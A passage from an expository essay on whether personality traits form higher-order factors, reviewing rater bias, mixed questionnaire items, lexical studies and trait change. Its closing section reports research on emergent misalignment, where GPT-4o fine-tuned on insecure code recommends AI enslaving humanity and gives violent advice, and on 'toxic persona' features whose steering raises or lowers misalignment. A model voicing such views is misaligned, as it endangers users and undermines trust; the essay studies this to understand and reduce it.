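| Şimşek and colleagues | Self and two others | .18 |

(The figure for Şimşek and colleagues comes from applying the shortcut above to their estimated trait correlations. Those between the two groups of traits average .075, compared with .40 among the stability traits and .43 for extraversion and openness.)

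Except in the samples with short acquaintance, every estimate from several raters is lower than every estimate from one. The difference can be small, as between Digman's .36 and the combined .33, though these two figures come from studies that used different questionnaires and are not strictly comparable.

The 2026 study by DeYoung and colleagues also counts against a general factor, because the correlation it found between the metatraits was inconsistent. The study used meta-analytic data and samples from the United States and Croatia. They used several raters and corrected for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. The correction, called ipsatization, rescales each person's answers relative to that person's own average, so someone who marks 4 or 5 for everything no longer appears high on every trait.

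DeYoung and colleagues call their result "some evidence against" a general factor, which seems right. An inconsistent correlation between stability and plasticity is compatible with a small positive one, but a general factor based on a small correlation would explain little of the variance in the traits. If stability and plasticity correlate .24 and each trait loads .5 on its metatrait, a general factor with equal loadings on the two metatraits accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in each trait.

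### How little shared bias it takes

Even the multi-rater estimates may be too high, because raters can share a bias. By the previous section's calculation, shared halo was too weak to explain the two groups of traits in Germany and Turkey, but it can affect the correlation between the metatraits much more.

Suppose stability and plasticity are unrelated, but two raters share a slightly favourable impression of the same people, which adds .03 to every correlation between one rater's scores and the other's. If the raters' agreement about each trait is .5, the analyst will estimate the correlations between traits in different groups as .03 / .5, or .06. This is close to zero, but if traits in the same group correlate .30, the estimated correlation between the metatraits will be .06 / .30, or .20.

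A bias too small to notice in the raw correlations can produce most of the .24 found among people who had known each other for years, because the metatraits are weak and even a slight link between them looks large by comparison.

Some of this shared bias may come from stereotypes. *Source Method Biases as Implicit Personality Theory* treats a rater's systematic errors as the rater's theory about which traits go together. If most people assume that cheerful people are reliable, for example, ratings of plasticity and stability will correlate no matter how many raters a study has.

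### Could informants miss a real general factor?

Defenders of the general factor can argue instead that a multi-rater model discards any part of the trait that only one rater sees. Self-ratings predict some kinds of behaviour better than informants' ratings do, and other kinds less well. The general factor in a single rater's answers has also predicted job performance and how much classmates like someone.

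This argument has some merit, but it applies less well to the general factor than to the individual traits. A person may hide worry, so informants could easily underestimate a link between neuroticism and something else. But social effectiveness is supposed to affect other people, who ought to be among the best judges of it. If colleagues can't see that someone is good at dealing with people, it is unclear in what sense that person is socially effective.

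Two informants generally don't agree with each other more than either agrees with the person they describe. The German students' informants, for example, agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the students. This also counts against the idea of a hidden inner personality, because two informants who see only the outside should agree with each other more than either agrees with the person described.

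Showing that the general factor predicts job performance doesn't settle the matter either, because, as with the metatraits, the Big Five scores that make it up could predict performance anyway. A better test would first estimate the five traits from several raters, then check whether the favourableness of someone's self-ratings improves the prediction. Even if it did, the reason could be that thinking well of oneself helps at work, rather than that it is a sign of a better personality.

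## Could mixed questionnaire items produce the two factors?

On Replication Index, Schimmack gives "adventurous" as an example of a mixed item, since it suggests both extraversion and openness. If a questionnaire counts the word towards extraversion only, open people will get higher extraversion scores than they should, and the two scales will correlate even if the traits do not.

Ashton, Lee, Goldberg and de Vries (2009) turned this into a general argument against the metatraits in *Higher-order factors of personality*. They showed that such mixing, in single items or whole narrow scales, could make the broad scales correlate without any higher-order factor.

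Mixed items could produce the two factors only if most of them mixed traits in the same direction. "Patient" suggests both kindness and calm, so counting it towards agreeableness makes calm people look more agreeable. "Sentimental" suggests both kindness and anxiety, so it has the opposite effect. If a scale contained equal numbers of both kinds of word, their effects would roughly cancel.

Suppose agreeableness and neuroticism are unrelated. The agreeableness scale loads .8 on agreeableness, but it also loads -.3 on neuroticism because some of its items are about keeping one's temper. The neuroticism scale loads only on neuroticism, at .8. The two scales share only neuroticism, so their correlation is -.3 × .8 = -.24.

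A few mixed items can noticeably change the correlation between two scales. If an agreeableness scale has ten items that each load .5 on agreeableness, and two of them also load -.5 on neuroticism, it will correlate about -.15 with a pure neuroticism scale of the same length.

A metatrait could produce the same -.24. If both scales were pure and the traits themselves correlated -.375, the scales would correlate .8 × -.375 × .8 = -.24. Researchers can't tell from the scale scores alone which explanation is right, so Ashton and colleagues argued that they must look at the narrower measures that make up each scale.

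### Why more raters don't help

If Tom rarely loses his temper, both his sister and his colleague may notice. Both will then rate him high on patience, which counts towards agreeableness, and low on neuroticism. Across many people rated this way, one rater's agreeableness scores will correlate with another's neuroticism scores, even if no rater is biased. Schimmack makes this point in another post on Replication Index.

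Adjusting for imperfect agreement between raters, as multi-informant models do, makes the false correlation larger. If each rater's scores have three-quarters of the loadings in the example, the agreeableness scale loads .6 on agreeableness and -.225 on neuroticism, and the neuroticism scale loads .6 on neuroticism. One rater's agreeableness score will then correlate -.225 × .6 = -.135 with another's neuroticism score. The two raters' scores will correlate .41 on the agreeableness scale and .36 on the neuroticism scale. Dividing -.135 by √(.41 × .36) gives about -.35. The analyst would report this as the correlation between the two traits, even though they are unrelated.

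Even less mixing would be enough to produce plasticity. If an openness scale loaded .8 on openness and .2 on extraversion, the correlation between the two traits estimated from several raters would be .2 / √(.8² + .2²), or .24. DeYoung found the same correlation in 2006 using four informants and the Big Five Inventory.

### Are the mixed items in the right places?

Ashton and colleagues tested their argument on three samples that had completed the Big Five Aspect Scales, which measure two narrower traits within each of the Big Five. A model with unrelated traits and some mixed scales fitted better than a model with higher-order factors. In the HEXACO inventory, which is based on a rival model with six broad traits, they also found measures of six traits that were uncorrelated with one another.

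DeYoung replied to this study in a letter that he later posted in the comments on Replication Index. He thought the comparison was unfair because psychologists already knew that narrow scales often mix traits, so a model without mixed scales was bound to fit badly. Ashton and colleagues had also used the data to choose the mixed scales, by adding the five secondary loadings that most improved the fit.

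DeYoung's best objection is that three of the five secondary loadings connected a stability trait with a plasticity trait, so they can't explain why traits correlate within each group. The only one that involved neuroticism connected it with extraversion, which doesn't explain why neurotic people are less agreeable and less conscientious. A fairer test would add the same secondary loadings to the higher-order model and check whether the metatraits still improved its fit.

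Mixed scales are common. In *A facet atlas*, Schwaba, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2020) analysed 268 narrow scales from 13 questionnaires that a sample of mostly white, middle-aged Americans had completed. Of these scales, 157 (59 percent) loaded above .25 on at least two of the Big Five.

But the pairs of traits these scales mixed don't match Digman's groups well. Among the scales that mixed exactly two traits, 35 mixed agreeableness with neuroticism, which could help explain the stability factor. Only four mixed agreeableness with conscientiousness, and five mixed extraversion with openness. Mixtures across the two groups were often more common, with 22 for extraversion and agreeableness and 15 for conscientiousness and openness. On average, about 14 scales mixed each pair within Digman's groups, and about 13 mixed each pair between them.

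Schwaba and colleagues were surprised to find so few mixtures of extraversion and openness, because the two traits usually correlate. Some of these mixtures even combined high openness with low extraversion, as in a scale for introspection. The counts are a rough test because they ignore the strength and direction of each mixture. The analysis also allowed the five factors to correlate, so some of the overlap between extraversion and openness could appear in the correlation between those factors instead of in mixed scales.

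### Counting items in the Big Five Inventory

Schimmack has proposed a more direct test. If extraversion and openness have a common cause, most openness items should also load on extraversion, all in the same direction. If only one or two do, those items are probably responsible for the correlation between the two traits.

Schimmack looked for mixed items in the Big Five Inventory, using an online sample. The model treated the five traits as unrelated and allowed each person's answers to also reflect halo and acquiescence. Only one openness item, about liking to reflect, had a secondary loading on extraversion, and that loading was slightly negative. Four of the nine agreeableness items had small loadings on neuroticism.

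Replication Index also lists how strongly each total score loads on every factor in the model. Multiplying these loadings splits the correlations among the stability scales into two parts:

| Pair of scales | Correlation | Part from mixed items | Part from halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | -.28 | -.09 | -.18 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | -.23 | -.06 | -.18 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .25 | .06 | .18 |

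(The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

In Schimmack's own model, mixed items produce only a quarter to a third of each correlation. With several raters, the -.09 they produce between agreeableness and neuroticism would look like a trait correlation of about -.15. Şimşek and colleagues estimated a correlation of .53 between agreeableness and emotional stability from several raters who used the same questionnaire, so an effect of this size can't explain most of it.

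The result for plasticity is similar. The openness scale loaded -.03 on extraversion, but it would need to load about .2 to explain DeYoung's estimate of .24. Schimmack acknowledges that the pattern of secondary loadings may differ between samples and suggests fitting an item-level model to DeYoung's data. His own model fixed most secondary loadings at zero, which could have hidden many weak ones.

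DeYoung also objects to the model because, in one person's ratings, a halo factor captures real differences in self-esteem and depression as well as bias. Removing it may therefore remove part of stability. If so, some of the -.18 attributed to halo in the table reflects real differences between people.

### Fifteen narrow traits

In October 2020 Schimmack published another test of plasticity on Replication Index, this time without any Big Five scale scores. The data came from online surveys in which Condon and Revelle had collected answers to more than 600 items from tens of thousands of people. Schimmack took the narrow traits that fall under extraversion or openness in two questionnaires, the NEO-PI and the HEXACO, and kept the four or five best items for each trait.

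This produced seven extraversion traits, including sociability and assertiveness, and eight openness traits, including imagination and novelty seeking. The traits within each group all correlated positively, so Schimmack defined extraversion and openness as what the traits in each group share. If plasticity exists, most of the 56 correlations between the two groups should be positive too.

Twenty-four of the correlations were above .10 and 12 were below -.10. Novelty seeking correlated strongly with all seven extraversion traits, which accounts for seven of the 24. The other openness traits had only 17 correlations above .10 and 12 below -.10. People with rich fantasy lives or progressive attitudes tended to be slightly less extraverted.

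A simple model with one extraversion factor and one openness factor did not fit. Schimmack added secondary loadings and other adjustments until it fitted almost as well as a model with no broad factors (a CFI of .917 against .936). In the final version, the correlation between extraversion and openness was slightly negative and close to zero. Novelty seeking loaded on both factors, more strongly on extraversion.

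Schimmack concluded that there is no plasticity factor and that most of what DeYoung says about plasticity is really about novelty seeking. On this view, extraversion and openness are separate causes of novelty seeking, and no higher factor makes them correlate.

Schimmack had co-authored the model by Anusic and colleagues that included plasticity alongside halo. In a conflict-of-interest statement at the end of the 2020 post, however, Schimmack reported having "never really believed" in plasticity and having included it mainly under pressure from DeYoung.

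### DeYoung's reply

DeYoung, whose own theory was at issue, replied in the comments. He ran an ordinary exploratory factor analysis with oblique rotation on Schimmack's published correlations. Extraversion and openness correlated .27, which corresponds to a loading of about .5 for each on a plasticity factor. DeYoung argued that Schimmack's adjustments had reduced the correlation, because each secondary loading can absorb some of the overlap between the two traits.

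DeYoung also objected to the choice of narrow traits. The HEXACO was deliberately designed to keep the correlations between its broad traits low, as were Saucier's Mini-Markers. Schimmack used substitute items from a public collection, but they could have inherited the same bias. This objection also weakens the argument that Ashton and colleagues based on their uncorrelated HEXACO measures, because low correlations between scales reveal little about the traits if the scales were chosen for not correlating.

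DeYoung did not see the few negative correlations as a problem, because a shared influence may raise extraversion and openness together while other influences, specific to traits such as fantasy, cancel its effect. That is possible, but it makes plasticity harder to test, because no particular missing correlation can count against it.

DeYoung said novelty seeking would be "a good direct indicator of Plasticity". If plasticity is a tendency to explore, he would expect novelty seeking to belong to both extraversion and openness. He had already predicted in 2013 that a questionnaire written specifically to measure exploration or curiosity would be very strongly related to plasticity.

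### How much depends on novelty seeking?

DeYoung's comment on Replication Index includes enough of his solution to calculate the correlations it implies between the narrow traits. Novelty seeking correlates about .42 on average with the seven extraversion traits, while the other seven openness traits correlate only .03 on average with those extraversion traits.

These averages give a rough estimate of the correlation between the two broad traits, if we divide the average correlation between the groups by the square root of the product of the averages within them:

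with novelty seeking: .08 / √(.53 × .37) = about .18

without novelty seeking: .03 / √(.53 × .40) = about .06

So most of the overlap in these data comes from a single narrow trait, as Schimmack said. The .06 may still be too high, because the data are self-ratings and Schimmack's model corrected for acquiescence but not halo. But it may be too low if the items were biased against plasticity from the start.

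The estimate of .18 is lower than DeYoung's .27 because oblique rotation also tilts the factors. In his solution, several traits have negative secondary loadings that partly offset the correlation of .27. For example, sociability loads about -.29 on openness, and fantasy loads about -.22 on extraversion. Schimmack's model has almost no correlation between the broad traits, so it needs a large positive secondary loading for novelty seeking. DeYoung acknowledges that a rotation with uncorrelated factors would have been equally valid.

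### Scales that nobody built to measure the Big Five

DeYoung tried to avoid the effects of questionnaire design by analysing 395 common adjectives that 700 people had used to describe themselves. He left out words that were purely evaluative, such as "awful", and words for physical or social facts, such as "tall" and "rich". He let every adjective load on all five traits and let the factors correlate.

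The results, which he posted on Replication Index, fit Digman's groups well. Extraversion and openness correlated .24, and the three correlations among the stability traits were between .21 and .26 (with neuroticism reversed). The six correlations between traits in different groups averaged .04. A halo effect of equal strength on every trait can't explain this pattern.

This is better evidence for the metatraits than the reanalysis of Schimmack's data, but it doesn't rule out mixed words as the cause. Oblique rotation moves the factors towards where there are many words. If English has more words for people who are kind and calm than for people who are kind and anxious, the factors for agreeableness and emotional stability will tilt towards each other. Ashton and colleagues argued that mixtures of two desirable traits are more common than other mixtures. DeYoung pointed out in reply that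 words such as "sensitive" and "sentimental", which combine kindness with anxiety, are common enough to form the core of one of the HEXACO's six traits.

The wording of items can also strengthen correlations across all five traits. Bäckström and colleagues found that items about competence create a shared factor. When the researchers sorted the items of one widely used questionnaire themselves, the first component accounted for 28 percent of the variance among scales made of competence items and 17 percent among scales made of the rest. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* compares the most and least flattering scales from one questionnaire. A model with five unrelated traits fitted the less flattering scales better in two samples, with CFIs of .85 and .89 against .82 and .83. These effects make a false general factor more likely, but they don't explain why the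 traits would form two groups.

### What could separate the two explanations?

Good fit can't settle the dispute. Wright and colleagues modeled their serotonin data with a stability factor, but when Schimmack refitted the data with a model that treated the traits as unrelated and some scales as mixed, the fit was acceptable (CFI = .976, RMSEA = .056, according to Replication Index).

Individual items are more informative. If agreeableness and neuroticism really correlate -.375, every good agreeableness item should correlate with neuroticism in proportion to its loading on agreeableness. An item that loads .6 should correlate .6 × -.375, or about -.23, and an item that loads .4 should correlate -.15. If mixed items are the cause, a few items will correlate strongly with neuroticism and the rest will not correlate with it at all, so removing those few should remove the correlation between the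 scales.

Researchers would have to choose the items in one sample and test them in another. Otherwise they could keep deleting items until even a real correlation disappeared. They would also need several raters to separate the effects of mixed items from halo. DeYoung and Schimmack nearly agree on this. DeYoung wants self-ratings and peer ratings on an unbiased selection of personality words, and Schimmack wants a representative set of items with controls for rating bias.

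A stronger test would use measured causes, such as genes. A gene that affects only neuroticism will be related to agreeableness items about keeping one's temper but not to pure agreeableness items about sympathy, while a gene that acts through stability should be related to both. Such a study would need a very large sample, because any one gene is likely to have a tiny effect.

For plasticity, the two sides would first have to agree on what to measure. DeYoung told Schimmack that he would give up the higher-order factor if good indicators of extraversion and openness shared no variance. Schimmack replied that DeYoung should provide a list of such indicators. The most important decision would be whether to include novelty seeking, since leaving it out of the 2020 data lowers the estimated correlation between the two traits from about .18 to .06.

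## Do the two factors recur across languages, cultures and ages?

In a lexical study, researchers avoid some disputes about questionnaire design by starting from the words in a dictionary. They collect a language's common words for describing people, ask several hundred speakers to rate themselves or someone they know on each word, and run a factor analysis on the ratings. DeYoung's analysis of 395 English adjectives was a lexical study with five factors. When researchers extract only two, one usually concerns honesty, kindness and obedience, and the other liveliness and courage. Saucier and Goldberg pointed out this pattern in 2001 and called the factors social propriety and dynamism. Later papers often call the first one self-regulation.

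### How often do they appear?

Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues (2014), in *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, compared Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish, Hungarian and two African languages, Maa and Senoufo. For each factor in each language, they took the 50 words that marked it best and looked for English translations that recurred across languages. Twenty English words came up in at least five languages, and 17 of these belonged to the same factor every time. The 17 included "honest" and "kind" for self-regulation and "active" and "brave" for dynamism. If words fell on the two factors at random, only about one of the 20 would be so consistent.

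The two African languages, Maa (the language of the Maasai) and Senoufo, are the hardest test because most of the speakers lived in rural areas and could not read. An interviewer therefore read the words aloud. Self-regulation is easy to recognise in both languages. In Maa, it contrasts truthful and respectful people with cheats and gossips. Dynamism is less familiar. In Maa, its high end includes wealth and health as well as courage, and its low end includes illness, poverty and bewitchment. In Senoufo, it contrasts luck and well-being with suffering and fatigue. These words describe how fortunate someone is at least as much as how exploratory they are.

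*Take 2 personality factors* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 11 lexical studies with 7,104 participants and found both factors in all 11. Nearly all the languages were European. Four are also among Saucier and colleagues' nine, so the two projects together cover 15 languages. In other research, similar factors appeared in Persian only when researchers extracted more than two factors, and they did not clearly appear in a 2013 study of Hindi.

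The two factors recur more reliably than the Big Five. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) reviewed eight studies that kept strongly evaluative words such as "wicked", which many researchers leave out. None of the eight replicated the Big Five. In Maa and Senoufo, solutions with three to seven factors did not agree well with each other or with those from other languages. If two factors appear even where the Big Five do not, they can't simply be what the Big Five have in common.

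### Are they the same as stability and plasticity?

Digman started from correlations among five traits, whereas a two-factor lexical analysis reduces hundreds of words directly to two factors. The lexical method can find two factors even if there are no metatraits. Suppose a language has 100 words each for agreeableness and extraversion but only 40 for each of the other three traits. If the five traits are unrelated and every word reflects one trait equally well, the two factors will be agreeableness and extraversion.

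The actual factors are broader than that, but these two traits dominate them. The table shows how strongly each of the Big Five correlates with self-regulation and dynamism. De Raad and colleagues' figures are averages across their 11 studies. Saucier and colleagues' figures come from 416 Americans who completed the Mini-Markers and rated themselves on words that had recurred across languages.

| Trait | Self-regulation (De Raad) | Dynamism (De Raad) | Self-regulation (Saucier) | Dynamism (Saucier) |
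|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .73 | .09 | .69 | .35 |
| Conscientiousness | .53 | .25 | .52 | .32 |
| Emotional stability | .19 | .37 | .43 | .45 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .72 | .10 | .79 |
| Openness/intellect | .18 | .32 | .09 | .33 |

Emotional stability is the clearest mismatch. It should belong with agreeableness and conscientiousness, but it is related at least as strongly to dynamism. The reason may be that neuroticism covers both anxiety, whose absence makes people seem bold, and irritability, whose absence makes them seem well behaved. In the American sample, anxiety and low mood correlated more strongly with dynamism (-.64) than with self-regulation (-.34), while irritability correlated more strongly with self-regulation (-.36) than with dynamism (-.26).

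Openness is the other weak point. Interest in ideas correlated .32 with dynamism in the American sample, but interest in art and imagination correlated only .06. Saucier and colleagues also searched more than 2,400 questionnaire items for those most closely related to each factor. The top 20 for dynamism are mostly about being at ease with other people, and none is about curiosity or ideas. Dynamism therefore looks more like social confidence than the tendency to explore that DeYoung describes. The top items for self-regulation are closer to his account of stability. They include respecting authority and following rules, and he expected stable people to conform.

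De Raad and colleagues also repeated Digman's procedure, extracting five factors in each study and then analysing the correlations among them. Agreeableness usually grouped with conscientiousness, and extraversion with intellect. Emotional stability grouped with the first pair in about half of the studies and with the second pair in the other half. Digman's model reached a CFI of .95 in only three of the 11 studies (German, Polish and Czech), although the RMSEA was never above .08.

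The two indices conflict because the traits were barely correlated, so even a good model could improve little on CFI's baseline, which assumes no correlation at all. The published fit figures imply a typical correlation between two traits of only about .06 in English and .14 in Czech and Filipino. In most of the languages the traits group roughly as Digman proposed, but these data contain very little correlation for metatraits to explain.

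When De Raad and colleagues pooled the 11 studies, the result closely matched Digman's, and emotional stability loaded .62 on the same factor as agreeableness and conscientiousness. But the typical correlation among the pooled traits is about .19, higher than in any of the ten separate studies for which it can be calculated. A pooled figure would normally fall within the range of the separate ones. Many words were missing from some languages, so the researchers had to estimate how people would have rated them, and this may have made the pattern look stronger than it is.

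### A national sample from Mongolia

Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia*, used a questionnaire instead of a word list. Their 1,500 respondents were a nationally representative sample of adults, including 372 herders. Mongolian social scientists helped adapt the items, and each item asked people to choose between two opposite statements or a point in between, which prevents them from simply agreeing with everything. The final version had three items for each trait. A second-order analysis gave these loadings:

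| Trait | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .80 | -.19 |
| Openness | .69 | .21 |
| Conscientiousness | .03 | .67 |
| Agreeableness | .24 | .56 |
| Neuroticism | .20 | -.60 |

The traits group as Digman proposed, with emotional stability alongside agreeableness and conscientiousness. But these are component loadings, and the two components explained 48 percent of the variance, not much more than the 40 percent expected from uncorrelated traits. This implies a correlation of roughly .2 between extraversion and openness, and of only about .1 among the three stability traits. Minkov and colleagues fitted a confirmatory model and found the two factors recognisable but less clear than in Western countries.

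Their results also allow a rough check for mixed items. In a longer version with 27 items, five of the seven openness items loaded positively on extraversion. The seven loadings averaged .08, and none was above .20. The same items' average loadings were .03 on agreeableness and .02 on conscientiousness. Small loadings on most of the items fit a weak but real correlation better than they fit one or two badly mixed items. However, the researchers had already dropped items that did not load well on their intended trait, which probably removed the worst of the mixed items.

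### Children and adolescents

The estimates from Digman's younger samples were too problematic to settle whether the factors exist in childhood. A larger Russian study used parents' ratings of 1,780 children aged 3 to 17 and self-ratings by 573 adolescents. It found two factors that held for both sexes and across ages. The first contained the three stability traits. The second contained extraversion and openness, but also two of the stability traits, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

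Russian children low on the first factor had more externalizing problems, such as aggression, and those low on the second had more internalizing problems, such as anxiety. Saucier and colleagues found a similar division among American adults. Lawbreaking correlated -.25 with self-regulation and -.01 with dynamism, while depression was more closely related to low dynamism. These results fit Strus and Cieciuch's account, in which low plasticity leads to internalizing problems. They do not support DeYoung's link between high plasticity and externalizing problems, if dynamism is a fair substitute for plasticity.

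The evidence on motivation is less consistent. DeYoung's theory ties plasticity to the tendency to pursue rewards. Among the American adults, a measure of this tendency correlated .26 with dynamism and zero with self-regulation. In the Russian study, however, it was linked to the first factor, which resembles stability.

### Do the traits change together?

Another study followed 645 young people of Mexican origin from age 14 to 23. On average, their plasticity rose, they became more agreeable and conscientious, and their neuroticism fell. These averages don't show that the traits have a common cause, because the people who became more agreeable may not be the ones who became more conscientious.

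Klimstra, Bleidorn and colleagues (2013), in *Correlated change of Big Five personality traits across the lifespan*, tested whether people who changed on one Big Five trait also changed on another. They reasoned that if dopamine affects both extraversion and openness, as DeYoung proposed, a change in the dopamine system should change both traits. Likewise, a change in serotonin, or the socialization Digman described, should change all three stability traits.

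The main sample was 14,886 Germans who answered 15 questions in 2005 and again in 2009. For each pair of traits, the researchers predicted the 2009 scores from the 2005 scores, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A positive correlation means that people who scored higher than predicted on one trait tended to do so on the other. The researchers also analysed data from 174 adolescents tested at ages 12 and 17.

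| Pair of traits | Correlated change, adults | Correlated change, adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, openness | .26 | .33 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .25 | .11 |
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | .09 | .27 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | .08 | .22 |
| Average of the other six pairs | .10 | .26 |

The adult results support plasticity and part of stability. Agreeableness and conscientiousness changed together, but emotional stability changed with them no more than traits from different factors changed with each other. Emotional stability was more closely linked to extraversion (.13). In the adolescents, the stability traits changed together slightly less than the other pairs did, and the strongest link was between emotional stability and extraversion (.43).

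Klimstra and colleagues suggest that taking on adult roles, such as a job or a family, may change all three stability traits at once. In support, they note that between the ages of 25 and 45, the stability traits changed together more than unrelated pairs did. But their table shows the largest gap among people under 20 (.22 against .09), most of whom have yet to take on those roles.

Klimstra and colleagues suggest that changes in extraversion and openness may be correlated because less verbal adolescents have trouble telling the adjectives for the two traits apart. The changes correlated .51 among adolescents with average verbal ability and .15 among those with high verbal ability. This gap is larger than chance would usually produce, although it is one of 20 such comparisons. Klimstra and colleagues also mention that dopamine has been linked to cognitive ability, which could explain the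 gap without any confusion about words.

Studying correlated change doesn't remove the older problems either. If some questionnaire items measure more than one trait, someone who becomes more outgoing will also seem to have become more open. Someone whose self-esteem has risen since 2005 may rate themselves more favorably on every trait, which could explain why even unrelated traits changed together a little. Earlier studies also disagreed with one another, and one that followed 125 women from age 21 to 61 found no correlated change.

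### Why biases recur too

The same two factors would not appear in 15 languages by chance, but they could if raters everywhere share a bias. When Saucier and colleagues extracted one factor instead of two, it was also much the same across languages, contrasting good people with bad ones, especially in moral terms. If recurrence were enough to establish a trait, it would establish a general factor too, despite the evidence from multiple raters that much of that factor is halo. Most lexical researchers ipsatize their data, which means they score each rating relative to the rater's own average. This does not remove halo, because a rater who likes someone can still mark "kind" above that average and "cruel" below it.

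*Higher-order factors of personality* offers words that mix traits as an alternative explanation for the two factors. Such words can also recur across languages, because different languages may combine the same traits. For example, keeping a promise to a friend is both considerate and reliable, whether the speaker uses Maa or English.

Most of the studies in this section had only one rater for each person. The German and Turkish study had three, but all three answered versions of the same questionnaire. In 2026, DeYoung and colleagues also included lexical data in their tests for bias.

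Saucier and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on what raters notice in other people. People low in self-regulation are likely to annoy or harm those around them, and people high in dynamism are more interesting to be with. Everyone has reason to notice both qualities, so every language may have many words for them. A two-factor analysis would then yield self-regulation and dynamism even if nothing in the brain connected kindness with diligence.

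## Why might good and bad behaviour in language models form one dimension?

When psychologists find that kind people also tend to be diligent, they can seldom alter a proposed cause to see whether both traits change. Researchers can do this with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training it on a few thousand new examples or altering the numbers inside it while it writes, and then measuring what else changes. Several such experiments suggest that many sorts of bad behaviour in language models share a cause.

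### How a language model gets its tendencies

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next in books, news articles, code and web pages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that good prediction requires modelling people. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, the language model has to represent what each of them knows and wants.

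A pre-trained model can continue a text but is only a rudimentary assistant. Developers therefore train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Such further training, which usually uses far fewer examples than pre-training, is called fine-tuning.

A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as lying or helping with crimes. Propensities can vary together across models, as traits do across people, so that models that lie more also help more with crimes. They can also change together within one model, when training that makes it lie more also makes it more willing to help with crimes. If nearly all propensities varied together in both ways, a single score would capture most of the difference between well-behaved and badly behaved models.

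### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known evidence that propensities change together comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 percent for the original. For example, it recommended that artificial intelligence enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour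 that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

The researchers chose questions likely to bring out such answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the 20 percent is not an estimate for ordinary conversation. But the original model gave no such answers to the same questions, so the fine-tuning must have caused the change.

The flawed code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, the first report on the effect, also tested a version of the training data in which the user gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

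### A change of character

Marks and colleagues explain both results with what they call the persona selection model. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, each new training example is evidence about who the assistant is, and fine-tuning shifts the model towards the sort of character who would give the answer in that example.

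Suppose that 1 percent of the characters who might be answering are malicious. A malicious character puts a security flaw in half of its answers, and an honest one adds one by accident in 1 percent. After one flawed answer, the chance that the character is malicious rises from 1 to about 34 percent, and after two it is 96 percent. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, and the chance would stay at 1 percent.

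(Fine-tuning does not literally calculate these probabilities. If it did, thousands of flawed answers would leave no doubt, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions. Flawed answers may also fit characters who are not malicious, such as sarcastic ones.)

The same reasoning applies to changes unrelated to good and bad. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. The two behaviours go together because someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century.

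If this account is right, a model's propensities should vary together when the corresponding traits go together in the characters people write about. Fictional villains are often cruel, dishonest and power-hungry all at once, more so than most real offenders. A model could therefore learn a strong good-versus-bad dimension from a stereotype, which would then affect its own behaviour, unlike the stereotype of a human rater who assumes that outgoing people are imaginative.

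### Features that raise and lower misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into 2.1 million features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text.

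Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment in both directions.

The most effective feature responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

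The change was also easy to undo. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. After the same amount of training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, the rate was 0.5 percent. This would be hard to explain if each bad habit were separate.

In 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions in turn, then steered about 30 promising features per model. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers. Steering counted only if no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

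| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering one feature | Rates after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 25 to 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 17 to 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 23 to 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 21 to 27% |

In the two Gemma models, changing one feature caused more misalignment than training on thousands of bad examples had. Steering in the opposite direction cut the misalignment of some fine-tuned models to about 1 percent. When Vetter and colleagues steered randomly chosen features in three of the models, this almost never caused misalignment, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the model.

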